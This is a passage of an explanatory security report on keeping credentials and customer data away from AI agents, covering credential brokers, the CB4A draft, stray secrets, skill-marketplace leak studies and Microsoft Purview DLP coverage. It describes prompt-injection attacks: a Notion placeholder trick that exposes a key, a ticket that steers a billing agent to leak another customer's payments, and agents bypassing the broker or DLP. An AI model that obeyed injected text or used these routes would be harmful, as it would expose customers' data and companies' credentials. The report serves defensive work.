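This improves on a policy based on groups alone, but the improvement depends on how the company produces the details. If the agent's software copies them from whatever the model requests, a misled model can request what the attacker wants, up to the limits of Bob's permissions and the agent's ceiling. Administrators can also make the details optional while they adapt older software, in which case only those two limits apply. As with Entra's tokens, Vault doesn't check the queries made after it issues a database account.

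### How a broker adds the credential

With a broker, the agent receives a placeholder in place of the secret. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* (May 2026) traces a request through Agent Vault, an open-source broker that Infisical develops:

1. The agent prepares a request to GitHub with the text `__github_token__` where the access token belongs.
2. A proxy setting in the agent's environment sends the request to the broker.
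3. The broker authenticates the agent, finds the rule for GitHub's address and decrypts the real token.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the token.
5. The broker forwards the request, which looks to GitHub like any other authenticated request.
6. GitHub's response returns to the agent through the broker.

If an attacker uses injected text to make the agent print its environment, they get a useless placeholder. The agent can still send requests to GitHub, and the broker will authenticate them.

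Anthropic now uses this method in Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how a developer stores a secret and lists the hosts that may receive it. The agent's code runs in an isolated environment, or sandbox, that holds a placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the secret as the request leaves. For MCP servers, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential and makes the call. Anthropic also sets up code repositories so the agent can upload changes without handling the access token. A misled agent therefore can't steal that token, but it can still upload malicious code.

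Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports, based on outside tests, that the stored credentials never enter the sandbox. Pluto Security also found that the network restrictions worked but are off by default, so the agent can contact any address on the internet. With the default settings, a misled agent can't send the stored credentials to an attacker, but it can send any customer data it has read.

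OpenAI offers nearly the same arrangement for its hosted sandboxes. When a company replaces a secret, however, Anthropic applies the new value to running sessions, while an OpenAI sandbox keeps the old one until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's store doesn't revoke it at the service that issued it or stop a session already using it.

### Where placeholders fail

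A placeholder works only if the agent's software sends it unchanged. Some services, including Amazon's, require the client to compute a signature from the secret, and a placeholder produces the wrong signature. Anthropic also warns that if the software exchanges the stored secret for a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

Where the placeholder appears in a request also matters. By default, Anthropic substitutes the secret in both the headers and the body, but it recommends limiting substitution to the headers because agents often assemble the body from the content they are working on. Suppose an agent has a placeholder for the key to Notion, a note-taking service, and follows injected instructions to write that placeholder on a new page. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key in the outgoing request. The agent could then read the key from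 the page, because Anthropic doesn't filter responses. Infisical's broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, so it seems vulnerable to the same attack with any service that stores text.

AgentCore Gateway, another part of Amazon's service, avoids both problems by preparing the authentication itself. The agent calls a tool on the gateway and never chooses where the secret goes. AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* explains that the gateway can then sign the request, attach an API key or obtain an OAuth token for the service. For older services that accept only a username and password, AWS shows how to add code to the gateway that takes the password from the secrets manager and builds the authentication header. AgentCore also lets agents fetch credentials themselves, so the agents of a company that uses it may or may not hold credentials.

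OpenAI's proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, and Infisical's broker also intercepts HTTPS traffic. Neither would log the billing agent in to a PostgreSQL database, which uses its own protocol. For that, the company would need an MCP server in front of the database, as in the Vault pattern, or a broker that supports database connections.

### The CB4A draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design. Hartman, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an Internet-Draft in March 2026. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so the draft has no official standing, and this version expired on 30 September.

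Hartman's main idea is to separate the decision about a request from the delivery of the credential, so that an attacker who takes over one component doesn't automatically control the other:

1. The agent signs a request that specifies the service, the action, the resource and the duration. Hartman's example asks for permission to post in one Slack channel for 60 seconds.
2. A policy component checks the agent's identity, the company's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It approves low-risk requests immediately and refers others to a person, who needs a second login factor for the most dangerous ones. This component can't access any credentials.
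3. A delivery component accepts the signed approval and retrieves the stored credential. It can't approve anything itself.
4. The broker logs every step in a system where neither component can change or delete entries.

The agent may attach a justification, but the policy component must ignore it because a compromised agent could write whatever text was most likely to win approval.

The draft allows the broker to deliver the credential in three ways. The broker can act as a proxy and add the credential to the request, as in Infisical's design. It can use the stored credential to create a short-lived token and give that token to the agent, which then calls the service directly. Or it can give the agent the long-lived credential and revoke it afterwards, which Hartman discourages because the credential stays valid if revocation fails.

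Despite the draft's name, Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the main method and keeps the proxy for services that can't issue or protect them. A proxy adds a network hop to every call, has to handle each service's format, and stops every agent if it fails.

An agent could disclose its short-lived token, so Hartman ties each token to a private key that the agent generates and must use to sign every request. Someone who steals the token would also need the key. This arrangement doesn't restrict a misled agent that still runs in its usual place, because the agent has the key and can sign whatever request the attacker suggests.

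### The Corvic experiments

Most accounts of brokers are descriptions by their makers, but researchers at the company Corvic also tested their own product, Corvic Security Vault. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two black-box experiments from 27 September 2026. The researchers ran code inside the product's sandbox and looked for credentials from there, without examining how the broker works internally.

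Each experiment had access to one connector, a stored credential for one service, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance. The 16 probes covered seven control domains:

- The researchers first had to show that the broker worked, since a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. Code that held no credential asked GitHub which account it was using, and GitHub returned an authenticated account.
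- They searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and other places where secrets often appear. They found no credentials.
- They sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive. No credential came back. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, so the broker had not attached the GitHub credential to it.
- They tried the internal addresses from which programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can collect credentials for their machine. Neither responded.

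All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. In the other experiment, the connector for the economic data service FRED failed because it was configured to have the broker send the key in a header, while FRED takes it as a parameter in the web address. FRED rejected the request and nothing leaked. The researchers scored function separately from security, so this failure doesn't affect the 16 security results.

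Infisical's placeholder method would avoid FRED's problem because the agent decides where the secret goes and can write the request in the form the service requires. But that same control makes the Notion trick possible.

The results are good evidence that the product kept one working GitHub credential away from the places the researchers checked. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform under attack. The experiments didn't include an agent under prompt injection, which the researchers call the most valuable next test. They also didn't cover redirects or a hostile service on the permitted list. The echo services were outside that list, so the probes couldn't show whether a permitted service might return the credential to the agent.

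### Custody is not authorization

Vendors disagree about whether an agent may hold a secret at all. HashiCorp argues that a credential lasting minutes or hours leaves an attacker only a "tiny window" to use it. Hartman also prefers short-lived tokens, with the private key as extra protection.

*Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, assumes that an agent's sandbox will eventually fail and therefore keeps all credentials out of it. Infisical agrees that an agent that can't be trusted with credentials shouldn't have them. Infisical makes the broker that TRM Labs wanted to use, and Bhinder contributed code to it.

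Bhinder and Infisical have the better argument about theft, because a key can't be stolen from an agent that never had it. Infisical notes that an agent can make hundreds of API calls in quick succession. An attacker's script can do the same, so five minutes is enough time to copy a customer table.

But Bhinder's own warning is mostly about misuse. Bhinder writes that a single prompt injection can make an agent with a credential do whatever the credential allows, from inside the company's network, in a way that looks like legitimate traffic. This remains true with a dynamic secret or a broker, because making a credential expire early or hiding it from the agent doesn't narrow what it permits. Suppose a customer's ticket tells the billing agent to look up another customer's payments and include them in its reply. An agent with a dynamic secret queries the payment records through its temporary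 account and posts the answer. If the company uses a broker instead, the agent sends the same query with a placeholder, the broker adds the credential, and the agent posts the same answer. The attacker gets the payment records either way, without needing the password.

Kenney and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own product. They rated eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. With the broker, the score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for an over-privileged connector. These scores are their own judgments, which they didn't test in their experiments. Even the last reduction looks too large, since they explain that a token with write permission keeps that permission wherever the company stores it.

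Narrower permissions and checks on individual actions would limit the damage. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, a fixed check, run outside the model, of each request's destination, method and content, and human approval for transfers, deletions and similar actions. The billing agent's payment key could let it retry a failed charge but not issue a refund. Its database role could cover only the tables it needs for repairs.

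Both designs can limit what an agent is able to do. Vault can create a separate account with suitable permissions for each task, which is impractical with shared passwords. A broker that acts as a proxy receives every request, so it can refuse a refund and allow a retry even if the payment service offers only one kind of key. This control is a stronger reason to use a broker than keeping the key secret. Companies lose it if they choose Hartman's short-lived tokens, because the agent then calls the service directly.

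A company can use credentials that are both short-lived and hidden from the agent. *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* (HashiCorp, June 2026) describes Boundary, a HashiCorp product through which agents connect to servers and databases. Boundary obtains a dynamic credential from Vault and inserts it into the connection, so the agent never sees it. In HashiCorp's demonstration, an agent investigates a failed web service, queries a PostgreSQL database for affected customers and, after a person approves, repairs the service. Each stage uses a new temporary account whose name includes the operator's name, and Boundary records the server sessions for later review. An intercepted dynamic credential can cause damage until it expires, contrary to HashiCorp's claim, but interception is much less likely with Boundary.

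### What a broker costs

A broker collects many credentials in one place, and Hartman's account of an attack on LiteLLM shows the danger. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes companies' requests to AI model providers, and it holds API keys for dozens of them. In March 2026 attackers inserted a credential stealer into its published software packages, and it collected keys and passwords from machines that ran the packages. Hartman gives an estimate of more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. LiteLLM is very close to being a broker itself because it adds keys to other programs' requests, though Hartman presents the attack as a reason to adopt a broker.

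Hartman's draft rates a compromise of the delivery component as critical and requires the component to erase each credential immediately after use, although the credential must still be in memory briefly. Infisical advises running the broker on a different machine from the agent, because containers on one machine share an operating system kernel and a single kernel flaw could expose all of them.

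Brokers can also create more copies of secrets. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP gateways create a new secrets sprawl problem for AI agents*, which draws on a post by the password company 1Password, warns that a gateway becomes another store of secrets if a company copies them into it. Bhinder wrote the integration between Agent Vault and HashiCorp Vault so that TRM Labs could leave its secrets where they were. However, Agent Vault evidently keeps a copy, because Bhinder's test procedure displays the same secret after Agent Vault has synchronised it.

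A broker must read a request before it can change it, but HTTPS normally prevents anyone between the agent and the service from doing so. A broker like Infisical's accepts the agent's encrypted connection in place of the service, edits the request and forwards it over a second connection. This works only if the agent's software trusts certificates issued by the broker. The broker can then read all traffic in both directions, including customer records. A gateway that the agent calls directly doesn't need to intercept traffic, but it handles the same data.

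Brokers can also fail, and Hartman's draft requires the broker to issue no credentials if the policy component, the delivery component, the secret store or the audit log is unavailable. This is the safe choice, but it means one fault can stop every agent that relies on the broker. Hartman expects that staff under pressure to restore service will be tempted to create undocumented workarounds, so the draft includes an emergency procedure that requires two people and ends after 30 minutes by default.

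Errors in the broker's code can be worse than an outage. Bhinder's examples are leaking a key, putting the wrong secret in a request, and allowing a request that should be refused. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, wrote the Vault connection for TRM Labs, and Bhinder had other agents review it on the assumption that it was wrong. One of the faults they found was that the broker never checked its Vault token at startup, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later.

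Finally, an agent may be able to bypass the broker. The proxy setting in Infisical's design is an instruction to the agent's software, and a misled agent could ignore it. Hartman recommends firewall rules that block direct connections to the services the broker covers. Connecting directly doesn't help an agent with only a placeholder, unless it finds a real credential elsewhere. In HashiCorp's demonstration, one of the agent's first commands printed the failed service's environment file. The file contained only a port number and a message, but companies often keep passwords in such files, and Boundary does not hide those passwords.

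## Credentials that agents find outside the secrets manager

A secrets manager controls access only to the copies of secrets stored in it. Suppose the billing agent's company keeps its production database password in Vault, but an engineer pasted the same password into a ticket during an outage. An agent that reads the ticket has the password. If the agent logs in with it, the database accepts the login as usual, and Vault logs nothing because it received no request.

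Stray copies of credentials are common. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report from GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, found that 32.2% of internal code repositories contained at least one hardcoded secret (a secret written directly into a file) in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public repositories. Of the leaks that GitGuardian recorded inside companies, 28% occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

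### Where agents meet stray secrets

An agent on an employee's computer can usually read whatever the employee can, and secrets collect in several places there:

- Environment files, often named `.env`, and environment variables hold keys for the programs a developer runs. The researcher behind *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, left four vendors' API keys in every agent's environment by accident. No agent needed more than one of them.
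- MCP configuration files tell an agent program which MCP servers to use, and often include the servers' credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required a credential. 53% relied on a fixed API key or personal access token, and only 8.5% used OAuth.
- Agent programs keep their own logins in files. According to SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), those of Codex and Claude Code may contain access and refresh tokens. Netwrix, a security vendor, examined 14 AI tools and found that they mostly kept credentials in unencrypted files in the user's home directory.
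- Browser stores hold session cookies, which let whoever has them continue a login without the password. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, describe an agent add-on with a script hidden in its logo. When the agent displayed the logo, the script sent the cookies to an attacker.
- Shell history keeps the commands an employee has typed, including any passwords in them. Claude Code keeps a similar record of the commands its user has approved, in a settings file inside the project. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) explains that developers can publish this file by accident along with their code. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* reports the file in 428 of about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. In 30 packages it contained credentials.
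- Chat messages and tickets contain secrets that people pasted while they were fixing something urgent. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the leaks it found only in such tools as critical, against 43.7% of those it found only in code.

Agents add two more places themselves: the output of their commands and the records they keep of their sessions.

The Shai-Hulud 2 malware attack of November 2025 gives some idea of how many secrets a development machine holds. The malware spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. Most of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers, and the malware didn't search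 agents' memory folders, so the figures for an agent user's laptop could be quite different.

### How a printed secret reaches the logs

Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, give an example of a key that reached a model although nobody had typed it into a prompt. The path has four steps, the last two of which come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code:

1. An agent runs `ps`, which lists running programs, to debug an experiment. The command that started the experiment contains an Azure OpenAI key, so the list does too.
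2. The agent program adds the output to the prompt, so the key goes to the model provider, which may retain it.
3. The program also writes the output to a transcript on the computer. Anthropic warns that Claude Code doesn't encrypt its transcripts, and by default it deletes them after 30 days.
4. If the company collects telemetry about tool calls, the key can end up there as well, and from there in the company's security logs.

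Some agents also write notes for later sessions in memory files. Claude Code's automatic deletion skips these files, so a password the model saves there can outlast the transcript it came from.

A model can also repeat a secret that is in its context. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that a scan of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 strings formatted like API keys in public posts and comments by 101 agents. The scan matched only the format, so some of the strings could be fakes or examples.

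### Leaks in agent skills

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed study of this route. They examined skills, add-ons that combine written instructions for an agent with scripts it can run. On 12 February 2026 the marketplace SkillsMP listed 170,226 of them, and the researchers drew a random sample of 17,022:

1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials and discarded matches that looked harmless, such as examples in documentation. This left 3,156 skills.
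2. They ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with injected instructions. 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously.
3. Three researchers compared what each of the 1,427 skills did with what its documentation promised. They judged 907 harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious.

The 520 careless or malicious skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 separate issues. A skill can appear in several rows of the table.

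| Type of issue | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Secret printed in console or debug output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Secret written into the skill's own files | 249 | 107 |
| Secret passed in a command line or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Secret left in temporary files, shell history or caches | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate attack, such as a backdoor or credential theft | 337 | 83 |

Developers often print a token while testing a script, which does little harm on their own screen. When an agent runs the same script, the printed token goes into the agent's prompt. One Google Workspace skill printed the user's access and refresh tokens this way.

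A "leak" in this study therefore often means that a secret reached the model's context, and an attacker would still have to extract it. Of the 520 skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were counted as leaking because they did so in the runs with injected instructions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that 466 of the skills leak during normal execution.

The researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours. SkillsMP removed the 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded secrets. The secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository that don't pick up deletions made in the original.

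The study covers one marketplace, and its code analysis traced secrets only within single functions in Python and JavaScript, so it probably missed some leaks. Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI assistance in the commit history of 72% of the hardcoded cases, and they suggest that coding assistants spread the habit of hardcoding secrets. But they give no such figure for skills without hardcoded secrets, and it could be just as high, since people who write add-ons for AI agents may often use coding assistants anyway.

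### What GitGuardian counted on public GitHub

GitGuardian scans public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub. It looks for known key formats and uses machine learning to classify passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. For 2026 it improved its false-positive filter and reprocessed its data back to 2021 so that the years are comparable. It also excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates.

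GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million new secrets added to public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian didn't confirm that every secret worked, and the total excludes private repositories.

GitGuardian drew attention to AI agents by reporting a leak rate of 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code, against a baseline of 1.5%. It identified these commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. It describes the rates as shares of commits that contain a secret, but they are probably secrets per hundred commits, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits also comes to 1.5%. The 3.2% also doesn't fit GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code, which peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) and fell to 13 by December. A yearly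 average can't be higher than the highest month, so the yearly and monthly figures must have been calculated differently.

Even if Claude Code commits leaked twice as often, this wouldn't show that Claude Code caused the leaks. From April onward, Claude Code commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, and a longer commit has more room for a secret. The projects probably differ too. A developer building an app on several AI services needs more API keys than one correcting documentation, and may be more likely to use a coding agent. The baseline also includes AI-assisted commits that lack the co-author line. And a person usually decides what to publish, which is why GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple tool failure.

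By December the Claude Code rate matched the human one. GitGuardian notes that the drop coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Better models may well have helped, but Claude Code commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so a very different group of people was using it by then.

By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found fewer apparent credentials in agents' code, using a closer comparison. It compared pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents with human ones from repositories where agents also worked. Patterns that look like hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but it had only 241 pull requests, about eight of them with a match, and its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. This study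 did not assign tasks at random either. Together, the two studies suggest that the size and kind of change matter more than whether an agent wrote it.

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them worked. Of these, 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which typically contain the database username and password. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides with instructions to write keys into the configuration file.

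### Cleaning up

To deal with stray secrets, a company has to find them, move them into the secrets manager, revoke the old values and keep new ones out of the model's context.

Most scanners compare text with a list of patterns, one for each type of secret. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners by changing the text around a secret. Mishra's own scanner caught more than 99.7% of secrets in ten contexts but only 52% when the secret ended in a hyphen, which some patterns don't recognise as part of the secret. About one in 64 tokens of one real type would end this way. The other two scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, are both widely used. Gitleaks missed every secret of six of the nine types it normally detects if the character after the secret wasn't on a fixed list. TruffleHog didn't have this weakness but covered the fewest types.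 These faults apply to particular versions, and Mishra fixed the hyphen fault, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a file contains no secrets.

Scanners also have to look in the right places. BoostSecurity offers a check that covers the login files and chat logs of several coding agents. With *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026), the user supplies the actual secrets, and the tool searches a folder for them and their common encodings. This avoids the problem with patterns but can't find a secret the user hasn't listed.

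Moving a secret into the manager doesn't change its value, so copies elsewhere on the same machine, in old commits and in other people's forks still work. If the deployment tool writes the secret back into an environment variable, the agent can still read it there.

Only revoking the old value makes the copies useless, and companies often don't do it. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The retest covered only publicly leaked secrets of types GitGuardian can test, and GitGuardian estimates that about a tenth of working secrets give access to little of value. Much like HashiCorp, GitGuardian attributes the delay to the number of systems that share a typical secret and may break without it. Revocation can't undo what a thief has already done, and the replacement will leak the same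 way if a script still prints it.

The remaining step is to filter secrets out of tool output before the model receives it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends that tools do this themselves before they return a result. That suits an MCP server the company wrote, but not a shell, where the agent can run any command. For such cases Claude Code offers a hook that can replace a tool's output. Anthropic's documentation lists several gaps:

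- Telemetry captures the original output before the hook runs.
- For built-in tools, Claude Code ignores a replacement in the wrong format and gives the model the original.
- The hook runs only after a tool succeeds. A failed database command may print its connection string in the error message, and Anthropic describes the separate hook for failures as a way to add context.
- If a user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code inserts its contents without a tool call, so no tool hook runs.

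A filter must also recognise the secret and leave the model enough information to complete its task. Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in synthetic agent sessions. A filter that replaced secrets with placeholders naming their type still leaked 23.5% of them, because some credentials were split up or embedded in other text. In a separate test with four models, replacing secrets and file paths with generic labels cut task success to 2.5%, partly because a model that sees only a label may treat the credential as missing. Xia and Park's tool, SlotGuard, substitutes a fake value in the same format and tracks related text across the session. It leaked none of the 852, and the models completed between 89.5% and 100% of the tasks, close to their results without a filter. Real sessions are messier, and Xia and Park don't promise that SlotGuard will detect every secret. SlotGuard also restores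 the real value when a local command needs it, so a misled agent can still use the key, as it can with a broker.

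## How data loss prevention is applied to agents

Many companies already use data loss prevention (DLP) software to stop customer data from leaving, but the software must first recognise it. Customer data is harder to recognise than a stolen key, which works only if every character is intact and so gives a filter something definite to look for. A payment history stays sensitive even after an agent shortens it, translates it or mixes it with other text.

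### How DLP recognises data

DLP products generally draw on five methods:

- Pattern matching looks for text in a known format, such as the 16 digits of a card number. Many formats include a checksum that exposes random digits. For card numbers, the software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number ends in zero.
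- Exact matching compares text with the company's own records. The company supplies its customer table as hashes, which are scrambled values that don't reveal the originals. The software hashes outgoing text in the same way and looks for matches.
- Document fingerprinting stores hashes of many short passages from a document. Another document that shares enough of them counts as a copy.
- A trained classifier is a machine-learning model that has learned from examples what a contract or a medical note looks like. It returns a probability.
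- A sensitivity label is a marker, such as "Confidential", that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. The software reads the marker and doesn't have to interpret the content.

A label can also encrypt the file, in which case Microsoft requires the user to have both VIEW and EXTRACT rights before an AI application may return the content.

Suppose the billing agent looks up this record:

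```
Customer 48213, Ana Okafor
Card 4111 1111 1111 1111
Failed charge: 249.00 EUR
Note: in hospital for cancer treatment, will pay in March
```

The card number fits the pattern and its checksum total is 30, so the software treats it as genuine. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the software would ignore the number. Random digits pass the checksum one time in ten, so products often also look for a nearby word such as "card". Exact matching finds the customer number and surname even if the agent leaves out the card number. Fingerprinting probably finds nothing, because it needs longer documents. A classifier trained on medical text may flag the note. The record has no label because it comes from a database rather than a labelled file.

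### Where DLP can inspect an agent

DLP software can look for sensitive data in the prompt, documents the agent retrieves, tool calls, the response, and file or network transfers. Purview, Microsoft's suite of data protection products, blocks at some of these points and only reports at others. The table shows where it does each for several kinds of agent, including those managed through Agent 365, Microsoft's agent registry.

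| Inspection point | Where Purview can block | Where Purview only reports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Microsoft 365 Copilot, some Copilot Studio and Foundry agents, agents that use the Purview SDK | ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, about a day later |
| Retrieved document | Microsoft 365 Copilot, by label | Agents in Agent 365 |
| Tool call | None documented | Agents in Agent 365 |
| Response | Messages and files between people and agents in Agent 365, agents that use the Purview SDK | ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, about a day later |
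| File or network transfer | Computers, browsers and networks that the company has set up for it | The same places, if the policy only audits |

An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from answering any prompt containing, for example, a debit card number. A milder rule lets Copilot answer but stops it from using the prompt in a web search. Microsoft warns that DLP checks only the text a user types, so it would miss a card number in an attached file.

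Copilot Studio agents gained a similar check in preview in March 2026. *Microsoft Purview securing data and enabling apps and agents* (Borges, 2026) explains that the check blocks sensitive data before the agent starts. It covers Copilot Studio agents published through Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it would not cover an agent on a company's public website. A prompt check would also do little for the billing agent, because that agent receives the customer record later, as a tool result.

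Copilot can also leave out files and emails that carry certain labels. The item may still appear in the answer's citations, but Copilot doesn't use its content. The rule depends only on the label, so Copilot will read an unlabelled customer list. The rule covers emails sent since the start of 2025 and files in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive storage. VPN Central's *Microsoft Extends DLP Controls to Block Copilot from Sensitive Files Everywhere* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to extend the rule to local files by late April.

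It is unclear whether DLP can keep documents from agents in Agent 365. Borges writes that DLP can stop an agent from using sensitive files, but Microsoft's reference page lists blocking only for exchanges between agents and people in Teams, email, SharePoint and OneDrive. The page lists tool calls and exchanges between agents only under auditing. By that account, an investigator could see that an agent called a tool, but a DLP policy could not have blocked the call.

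When DLP blocks an agent's response, the agent isn't notified and continues with its next steps. For example, an agent might be set up to email a list of failed charges to the finance team and then close the tickets. If DLP stops the email, the agent still closes the tickets. Microsoft tells each agent's owner to monitor the alerts and work out how the block affected later steps.

DLP traditionally covers file and network transfers. Purview's endpoint component can block an upload or a paste into an AI website on a managed Windows computer, and other components inspect traffic in the browser or on the network. Microsoft also applies endpoint DLP to agents that work on its cloud PCs. McDowell, who runs a consultancy for Microsoft security products, writes in *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* that the paste check ignores labels and any text under 30 characters,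 and classifies only the first 4 megabytes.

An agent on an employee's computer can also read files without pasting or uploading anything in the usual sense. Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint DLP for Data at Rest in the Age of Local AI* gives the example of a request to summarise a directory, which moves its documents into the model's context without using email or a USB drive. Palo Alto Networks sells software for this problem, but software that monitors only those routes would indeed miss the transfer. The documents still cross the network if the model runs on another machine.

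Agents that run on a vendor's machines can bypass endpoint checks too. In *Clarification on Purview DLP Coverage for Copilot “Computer Use” Data Exfiltration Scenario* (Raina, 2026), a customer describes asking Copilot to fetch a sensitive file from OneDrive, open Gmail in the browser Copilot controls, and upload the file. Neither endpoint DLP nor the company's Gmail block took effect. Microsoft's moderator could not confirm from the documentation that Purview covers this route. This is one customer's account and nobody in the thread reproduced it, but it fits how endpoint checks work, since the upload didn't happen on the customer's computer.

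Purview collects ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise conversations through a connector after they take place. McDowell compares this to email archiving, which records messages but does not block them. To block data on its way to these services, a company needs the endpoint, browser or network components. Claude was not on the browser component's list of inspected AI sites when McDowell checked, so McDowell recommends endpoint or network rules for it.

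A policy that can block activity may only log it until an administrator turns on enforcement. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot starts in simulation mode, and McDowell says the ready-made policies for AI websites also start in a test mode that has no effect on users.

### What Purview covers for each kind of agent

An agent's parent application determines which Purview functions a company can use. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* gave this coverage in June 2026:

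| Agent type | Information protection | Functions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot agents | Full | Labels, DLP, insider risk, communication compliance |
| Entra-registered agents | Full | Labels, DLP, insider risk, communication compliance |
| Copilot Studio agents | Partial | Classification, labels, DLP, insider risk, communication compliance |
| Microsoft Foundry agents | Partial | Classification, labels, DLP, insider risk |
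| Channel Agent in Teams | Partial | Classification, labels, DLP |
| Security Copilot, Copilot in Fabric and Facilitator agents | Limited | Classification only |
| ChatGPT Enterprise agents | Limited | Classification, insider risk |
| Claude Enterprise agents | None | Auditing and an overview of data risks |

Purview's classification detects and reports sensitive data. Its insider risk functions look for suspicious patterns of behaviour, and communication compliance looks for improper messages.

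The ratings are a rough guide at best. Copilot Studio is rated partial, even though its listed functions include everything listed for the agents with full coverage. The rating for Entra-registered agents is also easy to misread, because Microsoft specifies elsewhere that it covers only those that also use the Purview SDK, a developer toolkit. A company that only registers its billing agent in Entra gets no DLP for it.

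The page's introduction excludes Claude Enterprise from auditing, but its table includes it. The table is probably right, because McDowell also lists auditing as supported. Claude's connector was in preview and supplied conversations only from Claude Enterprise, not prompts or responses from the developer platform. A company that builds its own agent on Claude's API therefore can't inspect that agent's conversations through the connector.

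Microsoft has announced several changes around this table since it appeared:

- Coding agents: Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) reported in June that Purview would gain data-theft protections and risk detection for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw, all as previews. The rating of "none" for Claude Enterprise therefore doesn't settle what a company can do about Claude Code.
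- Foundry: Microsoft lets developers build agents on this platform, and Purview can check their prompts in preview. Microsoft (2026) postponed the general release from June to October. Microsoft charges for this check by use, and nothing changes until an administrator creates a policy.
- Network traffic: Microsoft planned to release DLP for traffic that passes through Entra Internet Access, its web gateway, by late October.
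- Other companies' applications: Microsoft (2026) expects to let administrators manage DLP policies for Google Workspace, Box and Salesforce from late December.

These are mostly planned dates, and the Foundry delay shows why a company should check its own Purview portal before it relies on one.

### New agents fall outside existing policies

When a new employee joins a group, that group's DLP policies usually apply at once. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* states that a new agent instance, by contrast, gets the functions its parent application supports but no policies that use them.

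For an agent instance created in Agent 365, Purview automatically audits interactions, detects sensitive data and includes the agent in its compliance assessments. An administrator must add the instance to Purview's other controls, including DLP, label encryption, insider risk and retention policies. If no one does, the agent can run for months without DLP, and Microsoft acknowledges that the system gives no warning.

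Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* explains that an agent outside every DLP policy never appears in DLP reports. An administrator who sees no violations could therefore conclude that the agents behave well, when DLP has never checked them.

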